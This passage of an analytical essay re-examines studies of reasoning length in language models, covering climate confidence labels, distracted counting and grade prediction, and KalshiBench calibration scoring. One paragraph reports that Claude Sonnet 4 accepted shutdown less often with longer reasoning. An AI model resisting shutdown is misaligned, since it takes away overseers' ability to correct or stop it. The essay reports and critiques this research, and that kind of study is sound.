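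| Best result, in the range of 64 to 192 tokens | 45.0% | 135 |
| Worst result, at 768 tokens | 35.7% | 107 |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% | 125 |

Accuracy began to fall beyond 256 tokens and recovered slowly past 8,192. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth describe the final score as slightly above the starting one, but both round to the same number of correct answers. On the cancer set, accuracy neither rose early nor recovered. It fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model reasoned at all, and was 62.2% with the most reasoning.

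They suggest that the model over-reasons, and that longer chains of thought may bring in spurious or circular arguments. This explanation fits the cancer results better than the climate ones. If 768 tokens of reasoning are too many, it's odd that a budget 32 times as large does no harm.

Another possibility is that medium-sized budgets cut the reasoning off before it is finished. Zhao and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy on short factual questions rose by more than 6% as the budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and they attribute the gain to reasoning that the smaller budgets had left incomplete. The climate score fell over the same range. But unfinished reasoning doesn't explain why the climate score was best at still smaller budgets. Knowing how many tokens the model actually used would help test this explanation, since the budget is only a rough guide to that number.

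### How much of the curve could be chance

A different 300 sentences would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies for this reason, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.417 \times 0.583}{300}} \approx 0.028.$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 5.6 percentage points either way. This gives the score without reasoning a range of 36% to 47%, which includes the highest score and just misses the lowest.

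This comparison is too strict, though, because the model saw the same sentences at every budget. An unusually hard set would lower all the scores together and leave the differences between them mostly unchanged. If two scores came from separate questions, the standard error of their difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 4 points here. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, that when both scores come from the same questions, the standard error of the difference is about as large as that of one score, or 2.8 points here. The true figure could be even lower, because two settings of a single model may well differ by less than two models do.

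The table divides each change by its standard error. A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for calling a difference statistically significant.

| Comparison | Change | Ratio, as if on separate questions | Ratio, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: no reasoning to best budget | +3.3 points | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Climate: no reasoning to worst budget | −6.0 points | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Climate: best to worst budget | −9.3 points | 2.3 | 3.3 |
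| Cancer: no reasoning to reasoning | −4.5 points | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The early gain on the climate set is 10 sentences out of 300 and could easily be chance. The fall from best to worst looks much stronger, but it compares two points chosen because they are the highest and lowest on the curve. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth mention nine budgets. If the true accuracy were the same at all nine, and each score varied independently by the amount Wang's rule implies, the best and worst would still differ by about 6 points on average. A gap of 9.3 points or more would occur roughly 3% of the time. With more than a dozen budgets, that chance would exceed 5%.

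The dip is probably real but not securely established. The low scores seem to span a range of neighboring budgets, which supports the dip because a single unlucky run would lower the score at only one budget. The fall on the cancer set is better supported because that set is more than three times as large, and a researcher would have chosen in advance to compare no reasoning with some reasoning.

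These results don't show that other models behave the same way. Repeating the sweep on Google's current models would be hard, because Google Cloud documents effort levels for them instead of a token budget.

### The growth in overconfidence

The evidence on overconfidence is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. To measure overconfidence, the researchers score the labels from 0 for low to 3 for very high, then compare the model's average with the true average, which is 1.50 on the climate set. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average was 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of reasoning. On the cancer set, its average went from 15.6% too high to 35.6% too high at 320 tokens.

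If the climate percentages are relative to the true average, the model's average label rose from 1.59 to 1.82, a net shift of 69 steps up the scale over 300 sentences. This is too large to be due to chance. Even if every label had moved by one step, some up and some down, the standard error of the average change would be only 0.056, and the actual change of 0.23 is four times that.

But overconfidence peaked at 384 and 320 tokens, less than a fiftieth of the maximum, which doesn't fit the claim that it "worsens with longer thinking budgets". At the budget that gave the best climate accuracy, the average label was already 0.265 too high, so about three quarters of the increase had happened by then. The same team also presented the climate work under the milder title *Think with Moderation*, but moderate thinking produced most of the overconfidence as well as the small and uncertain gain in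 accuracy.

Comparisons across models don't link reasoning to overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had the best accuracy without search (48.7%), and its average label was only 0.066 too high. Two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were 0.283 and 0.230 too high. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 300 sentences in one prompt instead of one at a time, its average label was 0.353 too high. This change in presentation increased overconfidence by more than the whole rise in the Flash sweep.

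The makeup of the test set may also matter. Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, took 612 conclusions from the same IPCC reports, and about 55% of them were labeled "high", compared with only a third in the 300-sentence test. A model that defaults to "high" in uncertain cases would do well on a sample with the reports' own mix of labels but look overconfident on this test. If reasoning makes a model rely more on the IPCC's labeling habits, learned in training, that could explain some of the measured overconfidence.

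### Whose confidence?

"Overconfidence" also means something different here than in the exam and trivia studies, where a model rated how likely its own answer was to be right. The prompt in *ClimateX* instead describes how climate scientists have rated a statement and includes the question "What is their confidence level?"

The label is therefore the model's answer, not a measure of its confidence in that answer. For example, the IPCC has low confidence in long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones. One model could correctly label such a statement "low" and give that label a 99% chance of being right, while another could label it "very high" and give that label only a 30% chance. The first model would have a lower average label despite being far more confident in its answers. The test doesn't include the probability that a label is right, so nobody can calculate an expected calibration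 error or an overconfidence gap from it.

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, measured something closer to a model's own certainty on a similar task. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each label for 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, which has the same four labels. Two Qwen models with reasoning training spread their probabilities more widely over the labels (with a variance of about 0.20 to 0.29) than ordinary Qwen models of the same size (about 0.06 to 0.11). All the models had to answer at once, without a chain of thought, so the difference reflects their training and not the length of their reasoning. The results don't show which group was better calibrated, but they give no sign that reasoning training makes models surer of their answers on this kind of question.

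The error measured by the Stanford test matters in practice because a person who asks a chatbot about climate risks may come away thinking that shaky findings are solid. The sweep suggests that a few hundred tokens of reasoning made this more likely with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the error is about how sure scientists are, and a model could make it while correctly giving its own guess low confidence.

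### What web search added

Letting the models search the web changed the results far more than any thinking budget did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth conclude that models lack access to the right evidence more than they lack reasoning ability.

Zhao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect something like this. They argue that a fixed model cannot gain information about the answer by computing more. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nothing in the question gives away. Confidence labels are less arbitrary, because the wording of a sentence offers clues. When the researchers gave all 300 sentences to OpenAI's o3, it eventually wrote a short script that assigned labels by looking for words, such as "high" for "very likely" and "medium" for "suggest". The script got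 40.7% right, about as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did without reasoning. RoBERTa, a small older language model that the team trained on labeled sentences from the collection, got 53.7%, better than any of the large models without search. The sentences therefore contained some clues that those models missed but that a system trained on the IPCC's use of its labels could detect.

The bigger problem with the search result is that the answers are online. Each test sentence comes from a public report that gives the label in parentheses at the end of the sentence, so a model that searches for the sentence can find the label and copy it. It could also copy the label from the *ClimateX* page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, where the team has published the labeled collection as a single file.

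Lu gave models the passage in which the IPCC lays out the evidence for a conclusion, with the confidence label removed. This was an easier task with three possible labels, and always answering "high" would score 55%. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, got 66% and 65% right, compared with 57% and 58% when they saw only the conclusion and a reference to its place in the report. GPT-4o improved from 41% to 58%. Even with the experts' own summary of the evidence, all three models scored well below 89%.

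A rough calculation shows how often the searches may have turned up the label itself. Suppose the model is always right when it finds the label, which happens for a share $f$ of the sentences, and is right with probability $a$ otherwise. Then

$$f + (1-f)\,a = 0.893, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{0.893 - a}{1 - a}.$$

If search only finds labels, $a$ is Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy without search, 0.487, and $f$ is 79%. If search always brings up evidence as good as Lu's, $a$ is about 0.66 and $f$ is 69%. In the second case, evidence accounts for about 17 of the 41 points that search added, and finding the label accounts for the other 23 or so. Gemini 2.5 Pro might use evidence better than the models Lu tested, which would lower the estimate of $f$, but the four-label task is harder, which would raise it.

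Search agents do find answers in this way on other tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. On the set where leaks were most common, the agent was right 97.5% of the time when it had opened a page with the answer but had not come across the question's wording or source elsewhere. It was right 61.7% of the time when it had found only the wording or source, well below its overall 87.3%. They also found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions.

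The models that searched in the Stanford comparison were also reasoning models, so it compares reasoning with search to reasoning alone. Looking up the label is the right method for someone who wants to know how confident the IPCC is in a published finding, and the 89% is good news for them. That figure is a less useful guide to new claims that no panel has rated, or to forecasts, whose answers aren't on any page yet. Blocking every page that contains the test sentence would show how well the models judge the evidence when they cannot copy the label.

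## Predicting grades and counting fruit when the prompt contains irrelevant details

The climate and cancer tests gave models only a sentence or the name of a substance. Many real questions include more detail than the answer needs, and longer reasoning gives a model more chances to use the wrong details. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks of this kind to look for cases where longer reasoning makes performance worse. They tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

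Only one of the main tasks, predicting a student's grade from a description of their daily routine, requires judgment under uncertainty. The others, counting two objects and solving logic puzzles, have answers that a model can work out, but distraction is easiest to see in them. Models were not asked to state their confidence in any of the tasks, so the results measure accuracy, not calibration.

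### Three ways to vary the length

In their controlled setup, Gema and colleagues stated a thinking budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt, added a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told the model in capital letters to use all of its thinking tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high effort settings. To test the models without reasoning, they turned thinking off in the Claude models and gave the open models an empty reasoning section. They could not turn reasoning off in OpenAI's models, so those results compare only different amounts of reasoning.

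In the natural setup, the researchers prompted models to think step by step without mentioning length. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Each rank includes one answer to every question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain differences in accuracy between ranks. However, longer answers could still be less accurate because mistakes made them longer.

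The cautioned setup names a budget but tells the model that it need not use all of it.

Models in the "no reasoning" condition of these experiments sometimes still reason in their visible answers. In one published example, Claude Opus 4 wrote several lines of working even though its thinking was turned off and it was told to answer directly. Some of the comparisons are therefore between brief and long reasoning.

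### Predicting a student's grade

The grades come from a public survey of university students. Each record lists how many hours a day a student spends on study, extracurricular activities, sleep, socializing and physical activity, along with their stress level and gender. The model has to predict the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers used 500 students' records and ran the test with 0, 8 and 16 examples in the prompt.

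They call their error measure the root mean squared error, but according to their appendix they took the square root for each prediction separately and then averaged. For predictions $\hat g_i$ and real grades $g_i$, that gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sqrt{(\hat g_i - g_i)^2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\hat g_i - g_i|,$$

which is the average distance between prediction and grade. The paper plots these errors without listing them. For the Claude and OpenAI models, the charts run from about 0.5 to 0.9 of a grade point.

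Without examples, four of the nine models got worse with longer reasoning in the controlled setup: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Qwen3-32B improved, and the other four showed no clear trend. The paper's summary table does not support one of its chart captions, which describes the decline as universal. In the natural setup, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

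R1's errors call for particular caution because the model sometimes gave the student's ID number instead of a grade, and the researchers capped such errors at 1,000 instead of removing them. A single answer of 597, the ID in a published example, would raise the average error over 1,500 predictions by about 0.4, eight times the smallest change that can count as a trend.

### Which details the predictions followed

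To see why predictions got worse, Gema and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the real grades and with each model's predictions. The table gives their results for Claude Opus 4.

| Correlation with | Real grades | Predictions, no reasoning | Predictions, 1,024-token budget | Predictions, 16,384-token budget | Predictions, 16,384-token budget and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
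| Study hours | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Stress level | 0.58 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.66 |
| Sleep hours | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Physical activity | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.56 | −0.52 | −0.45 |
| Real grade | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

They describe this as a shift from a reasonable assumption, that study hours matter most, to plausible but less predictive features such as sleep and stress. They are right about sleep, which had almost nothing to do with the real grades, but stress was the second-best predictor in the table. Stressed students got better grades, presumably because they studied more. With reasoning on, all nine models tended to predict lower grades for highly stressed students, so they were right to consider stress but got the direction of the relationship wrong.

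The correlations are only a rough guide to the weight a model gives each feature, because the features depend on each other. In every record the paper prints, the five activities add up to 24 hours, so an extra hour of study means an hour less of something else. A model that predicts higher grades for more sleep and lower grades for more stress will tend to predict lower grades for students who study a lot, even if it also gives study hours a positive weight. This may be why the predictions of R1 and QwQ-32B correlated negatively with study hours once reasoning was on.

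Most of the shift in Opus 4 came with the smallest reasoning budget. Going from no reasoning to 1,024 tokens accounted for 0.23 of the 0.27 rise in the correlation with sleep, and 0.13 of the 0.21 change in the correlation with study hours. Similarly, most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's added overconfidence on the climate statements came with the first few hundred tokens.

Opus 4 was also poor at this task before it did any reasoning. Its predictions correlated 0.30 with the real grades, the best result of any model at any reasoning length without examples. A straight-line formula based only on study hours would have reached 0.73. So in this experiment, reasoning worsened predictions that were already weak.

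### Why the errors grew

A shift between features cannot fully explain the growth in error. Among the OpenAI models, o3-mini's error grew the most, but at higher effort its predictions correlated slightly more with both study hours (0.21, up from 0.15) and the real grades (0.13, up from 0.10).

Correlation ignores two things that affect error: the average level of the predictions and how widely they vary. Let $m$ be the gap between the average prediction and the average grade, $s_p$ and $s_g$ the standard deviations of predictions and grades, and $r$ the correlation between the two. The mean squared error is then

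$$\mathrm{MSE} = m^2 + s_p^2 + s_g^2 - 2\,r\,s_p\,s_g.$$

For a given $r$, the error is smallest when $m = 0$ and $s_p = r\,s_g$, where it equals $(1-r^2)\,s_g^2$. A forecaster whose predictions correlate only weakly with the grades should therefore guess close to the average for everyone. If Opus 4 had done this at every length, the drop in $r$ from 0.30 to 0.14 would have raised the square root of the error by only about 4%. But if predictions with $r = 0.14$ vary as much as the real grades do, the square root of the error is about 31% larger than if the model had given every student the average grade.

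Long reasoning could easily cause this second kind of damage, since it gives the model more chances to find reasons to move a prediction away from the average. In one published example, a student with a grade of 7.3 studied for 6.2 hours a day and spent nine hours on physical activity. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with the 1,024-token budget and 5 with the largest budget. In its longest chain of thought, it dwelt on how exhausting so much exercise must be. One example can't show how common this is, and the paper doesn't report the level or spread of the predictions, so it's still a guess that level and spread account for much of the added error.

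Reasoning can also improve a bad first guess, as it did for Qwen3-32B. Without reasoning, the model's predictions were close to a simple rule that high stress means low grades. They correlated −0.87 with stress and −0.43 with the real grades. With the most reasoning, these correlations were −0.59 and −0.17. The predictions still ranked students worse than random guessing would, but by a smaller margin.

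### Why examples helped and advice did not

Adding 8 or 16 students with their real grades to the prompt lowered every model's error. It also removed the effect of reasoning length in eight of the nine models. The exception was again o3-mini, which still got worse with more reasoning.

Gema and colleagues read the chains of thought and found that the models looked for the most similar students among the examples. One student studied 9.5 hours a day, slept 5.4 and reported high stress. Opus 4 matched her with a student who studied 9.4 hours, slept 5.2, also reported high stress and had a grade of 8.98. It predicted 8.7 without reasoning and 8.9 with long reasoning. Her true grade was also 8.98.

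Examples also show a model the typical grade, how much grades vary, and that stressed students in this survey do well, none of which it can learn by reasoning about student life in general. With 16 examples, Opus 4's predicted grades correctly rose with stress and were unrelated to sleep at every reasoning budget.

Telling the models which feature matters most was much less effective. In an experiment added to the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025, Gema and colleagues ended the prompt with a sentence saying that studies often find the strongest predictor to be study hours or, in a vaguer version, "time investment". Errors still grew with longer reasoning in every model except Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. The researchers attribute this to the models relying too heavily on the hint and neglecting the other features.

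That is odd if the original problem was relying on the wrong features, because study hours alone predict grades better than Opus 4 did even when it had 16 examples. The problem is more likely that the hint leaves out how many grade points an hour of study is worth and what grade to expect with no studying.

Examples help only if they resemble the case to be predicted. In another test, the researchers built a dataset of three groups of students. Students who studied more tended to have higher grades across the whole dataset but lower grades within each group.

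| Source of the examples | Average error |
|---|---|
| Same group as the student | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| All groups mixed | 0.5 to 0.65 |
| A different group | 1.2 to 1.5 |

The errors barely changed between 100 and 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Longer reasoning stopped hurting performance when the prompt included examples, but it didn't help the models notice that the examples were misleading.

### Counting to two

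The counting questions have a clear right answer, which is always 2. In a typical question, the user has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The model is asked how many fruits the user has. Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 questions with one to five mathematical distractors like this riddle, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code.

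In both the controlled and natural setups, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time on prompts with mathematical distractors when it used little or no reasoning, and 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With code distractors, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup.

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% on questions with five mathematical distractors. These figures compare its shortest answers with its longest in the natural setup. R1 showed no clear decline when the researchers set the reasoning budget, so its drop is weak evidence that length caused the errors. Opus 4's drop is better evidence, though it is smaller.

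o3 stayed close to perfect on the mathematical distractors in the controlled setup. On the code distractors it improved with more effort, but it was less accurate than Opus 4 was even after Opus 4's decline. A model that gets worse with reasoning can still be the better choice.

One of Opus 4's mistakes shows how the distraction works. In the prompt, the user has a board game and a video game. The prompt also includes a 13% probability that the games are imported, a 61% probability about who gave them, and a friend's statement that there are probably no more than 38 games and that the number is probably even. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With the largest reasoning budget, it arrived at 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages as possible clues to "a deeper mathematical relationship", and it answered 26, which is 13 times 2.

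This makes no sense as a way to count, but it might be sensible on an exam, where the numbers in a question are usually relevant. Other tests support this interpretation. When the distractors were remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the behavior of language models, accuracy fell by at most about 2 points. Distractors seem to do the most harm when they look like part of a calculation.

The researchers also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. In one, they gave the 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Opus 4 and R1 got worse with longer reasoning in the controlled setup, and their chains of thought often included the name of the famous puzzle followed by an attempt to solve it.

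o3 did poorly on these questions when the puzzle was easy to recognize, but its accuracy *rose* as the researchers added distractors. They think the extra text hid the resemblance to the famous puzzle, leaving o3 to answer the actual question. They couldn't read o3's reasoning, so this is an inference from its scores.

### How mixed the results are

Gema and colleagues summarize their main tasks in a table of 45 combinations of task and model for each setup. They count a rise or fall only if the confidence intervals don't overlap and accuracy changes by more than 2 points, or grade error by more than 0.05. The totals below add up their entries, with "better" and "worse" referring to performance with longer reasoning.

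| Task (nine models each) | Controlled: worse | Controlled: better | Controlled: flat or noisy | Natural: worse | Natural: better | Natural: flat or noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting, code distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
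| Logic puzzles | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 24 |

When the researchers set the reasoning length, longer reasoning helped as often as it hurt, and about half the combinations showed no clear effect. Eight of the 11 declines were in Claude models. The other three were on the grades task, two in o3-mini and one in R1.

Results on the logic puzzles depended heavily on the setup. Each of the 200 puzzles gives clues about people standing in a row, and the model has to work out, for example, who supports which football team. In the natural setup, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. In the controlled setup, none clearly got worse and four improved.

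Gema and colleagues conclude that models overthink more when they choose how long to reason. They found that in the longest answers, models often tested every possible arrangement and second-guessed sound deductions. But the same pattern would appear if models write more when they are stuck. The improvements in the controlled setup favor that explanation, because requiring longer reasoning should have hurt at least some of the models if length itself made answers worse.

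Accuracy declined little on existing benchmarks. Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 stayed about equally accurate at all reasoning lengths on four sets of school arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant details added. The models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens per problem, so these results provide little evidence about very long reasoning. The same three models mostly held steady or improved on nine tasks from an earlier competition to find cases where *larger* models do worse.

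The researchers also ran 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety. On the set about being shut down, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and barely changed for R1. Gema and colleagues focused on this set because its trends were clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. These questions have no correct answer, so the result can't show that a model's judgment got worse, only that its stated attitude can depend on how long it reasons.

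### What the controlled setup settles

The objection that confusion causes both long answers and wrong ones applies fully to the natural setup. In the controlled setup, confusion alone cannot explain why Opus 4's accuracy declines from one requested budget to the next. Although the charts plot accuracy against the number of tokens the models actually used, each point averages all the answers at one requested budget.

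The controlled setup has a different weakness because it changes the instructions along with the length of the reasoning. Telling the model to spend 16,384 tokens counting two fruits implies that the question is harder than it looks. The no-reasoning prompt implies the opposite by telling the model to answer directly.

The cautioned setup, which removes the instruction to use the whole reasoning budget, weakened some effects but didn't eliminate them. All three Claude models still got worse with mathematical distractors, but Opus 4 declined less with code distractors, and both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined less on grade prediction. Changing the prompt's wording can even reverse a result. On the logic puzzles, o3-mini improved with more reasoning when the prompt required it but got worse when the prompt made it optional.

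Another fair objection is that Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to produce inverse scaling. They say they built new tasks because existing benchmarks didn't show it. Tasks chosen this way can show that inverse scaling exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. They also acknowledge that most of their tasks are artificial.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 still got worse with longer reasoning on 200 counting questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote with more natural-sounding distractors, which partly answers the objection that the original distractors were artificial. The grades task is the closest to a real judgment because it uses survey data instead of invented riddles. Fewer than half the models got worse with longer reasoning on that task, and a few relevant examples fixed the problem in most of those.

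All nine models date from the first half of 2025, and we don't know whether the effect persists in the models of 2026. A rerun could compare only effort settings on the newest models that don't allow reasoning to be turned off. It would also need new questions, because the originals are public and a newer model might have seen them, even though they carry a marker meant to keep them out of training data.

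## The KalshiBench prediction market test and what its tables show

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models, newer than those in the grades task, on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Unlike the grades task, the test asked the models how confident they were in each answer. Kalshi is a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so every question eventually gets a definite answer. All 300 questions resolved after October 1, 2025, later than the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have read the outcomes.

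GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, had the worst expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models, 0.395. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, 0.120. Their accuracy was much closer, at 65.3% for GPT-5.2 and 69.3% for Claude. Nel calls this a "reasoning paradox" and suggests that a model may use a long chain of thought to justify its first guess, which raises its confidence without making it right more often.

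GPT-5.2 seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer, but Nel scored that number as the probability of "yes". The tables in the paper's appendix suggest that this mismatch explains most of the difference.

### Confidence in what?

The prompt had each model write out its reasoning, answer "yes" or "no", and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its "confidence that the answer is 'yes'". A model that gives an event a 10% chance should therefore answer "no" and write 10.

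GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 on only one of 300 questions. Taken literally, the other 299 numbers mean that "yes" was at least as likely as "no". But the model answered "no" 231 times, so at least 230 of those answers came with a number of 50 or more.

GPT-5.2's accuracy also rules out reading its stated confidence literally, as the probability of "yes". Only 121 of the questions (40.3%) resolved "yes", so a model that rated "yes" more likely on 299 of them would have been right about 40% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 65.3% of the time. When it answered "no" and wrote 90, the 90 was evidently its confidence in "no".

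The table that groups answers by confidence shows how Nel scored these numbers. Its "accuracy" column must count questions that resolved "yes" rather than correct answers. The column averages 40.3% over all the bins for both GPT-5.2 and Claude, which is the share of questions that resolved "yes", although Claude was right 69.3% of the time. In GPT-5.2's top bin, for confidence of 90% and up, the column gives 33.7%, but Nel also reports that GPT-5.2 was wrong on 27.7% of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence, which means it was right on about 72%.

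Comparing a stated probability of "yes" with how often "yes" happened is the correct test if the model has stated a probability of "yes". If it has stated confidence in its own answer, the test produces a large error even for a perfect forecaster. Write $\bar y$ for the share of questions that resolved "yes", with $C$ and $A$ again standing for average confidence and accuracy. The gap that Nel's scoring measures splits into two parts:

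$$C - \bar y = (C - A) + (A - \bar y).$$

For GPT-5.2, the total is 39.8 percentage points: 14.8 from overconfidence and 25.0 from reading the number the wrong way. The published ECE is 39.5 points because the only number below 50 was entered as 3% for "yes" instead of 97% for "no". A perfectly calibrated model with GPT-5.2's accuracy that stated confidence in its own answers would have had an ECE of at least 25 points on this test, twice Claude's.

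### All five models, read the other way

GPT-5.2 was the extreme case, but three of the other four models mixed the two kinds of number. The table below shows how many "no" answers must have come with a number of 50 or more, along with a recalculated overconfidence gap. The recalculation treats a number of 50 or more as confidence in the model's answer, and a lower number as the probability of "yes".

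| Model | "No" answers with a number of 50 or more | ECE as scored | Average confidence, re-read | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap, re-read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 14 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | at least 161 | about 0.28 | 73.5% | 64.3% | 9.2 points |
| Kimi-K2 | at least 141 | about 0.30 | 79.3% | 67.1% | 12.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B | at least 108 | about 0.30 | 81.5% | 65.7% | 15.8 points |
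| GPT-5.2, highest effort | at least 230 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures. A few answers from three of the models are missing from the confidence table.)

Claude had the best ECE at least partly because it mostly followed the instruction, while GPT-5.2 followed it least and had the worst ECE. On the second reading, GPT-5.2 is still overconfident, but only about as much as Qwen3-235B, and it no longer stands out from the group.

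This is an inference from totals, because the tables don't pair each answer with its number. They can't show whether GPT-5.2 misunderstood the prompt or some step in processing its output changed the numbers. The individual responses would show which happened. Nel posted the paper on December 17, 2025, and does not appear to have corrected or revised it since.

### How much overconfidence is left

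GPT-5.2's gap of 14.8 points is too large to attribute to chance. An accuracy of 65% on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 95% range for the gap is roughly 9 to 20 points, while Claude's range includes zero.

On this reading, the two models' gaps differ by 10.4 points. GPT-5.2's higher confidence accounts for 6.4 points and its lower accuracy for the other 4. Even this may slightly understate Claude's gap. If we ignore Claude's written answers and score it on whichever side it gave the higher probability, its accuracy drops to 66% and its gap grows to 7.8 points.

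Perhaps the most useful comparison is between the models' most confident answers. Claude was at least 90% confident in yes or no on 56 questions, and was wrong on 13 of them (23%). GPT-5.2 was wrong only slightly more often at that level of confidence (27.7%), but it was that confident on about 105 questions. On the rest, GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 72% and it was right about 62% of the time. So its more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right, but a user who took "95%" at face value would have been badly misled.

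ECE is also noisy on a test of this size. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models cluster their answers on a few round numbers, which leaves many bins sparse or empty and makes the calibration estimate unreliable. Some KalshiBench bins contain only one or two answers. Claude spread its answers more evenly than the other models, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same 300 probabilities would still have an average ECE of about 0.06, because outcomes in small bins stray from their expected rates by chance.

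The misreading affects a second headline as well. Nel reports that only Claude had a positive Brier skill score, which is

$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{B_{\text{model}}}{B_{\text{reference}}}.$$

A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, the overall rate of "yes", would get a Brier score of 0.241 (0.403 × 0.597). Claude did better, at 0.227. GPT-5.2's score is about 0.43 if its numbers are treated as probabilities of "yes", far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but roughly 0.26 if they are treated as confidence in its answers. GPT-5.2 probably did slightly worse than the constant forecast. The tables don't give enough detail to tell how the other three models compare with it.

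### Later tests on prediction markets

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, repeat the original headline that frontier models were mostly worse than the base rate on the Kalshi questions, without raising the problem. In their own test, they took 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and had each model return a probability without searching the web. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models beat a constant forecast, with Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 compared with about 0.216. Some of those questions resolved before the newer Claude models' training data ended, but the best score came from Opus 4.1, whose data stopped in March 2025, before any of those questions resolved. None of the models came from OpenAI, so the test provides no evidence about GPT-5.2.

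The closest thing to an independent check on GPT-5.2 is *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), which tested ten models, including all five of Nel's, on 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. Its skill score uses the market price at that moment as the reference, which is much harder to beat than a constant. Without web search, as in KalshiBench, GPT-5.2 scored highest of Nel's five at about −0.39, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about −0.59. With search, Claude rose to −0.07, the best of the ten, and GPT-5.2 came third at −0.25.

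In these markets, 73% of the outcomes were "no". A model would score terribly if it reported confidence in its own answers and those numbers were scored as probabilities of "yes". GPT-5.2 was therefore presumably reporting actual probabilities of "yes", and they were competitive. I would not rely on the exact ranking, though.

 Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't state GPT-5.2's effort setting, and their score mixes calibration with discrimination.

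### No comparison of more reasoning with less

Even if Nel interpreted every number in KalshiBench correctly, the test could not show that reasoning harms calibration. It compares five models from five developers, which differ in more than how much they reason. The prompt told all five to reason before answering, so there is no condition without a chain of thought, and Nel ran no model at two effort settings. GPT-5.2's overconfidence could come from its highest effort setting or from OpenAI's training, and it might have been just as large at low effort. Studies that did vary effort within a model have mixed results. Brier scores in the GPT-5 family improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.121 at high effort in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), but extra effort did not improve calibration on average in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*.

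### Asking for the right number

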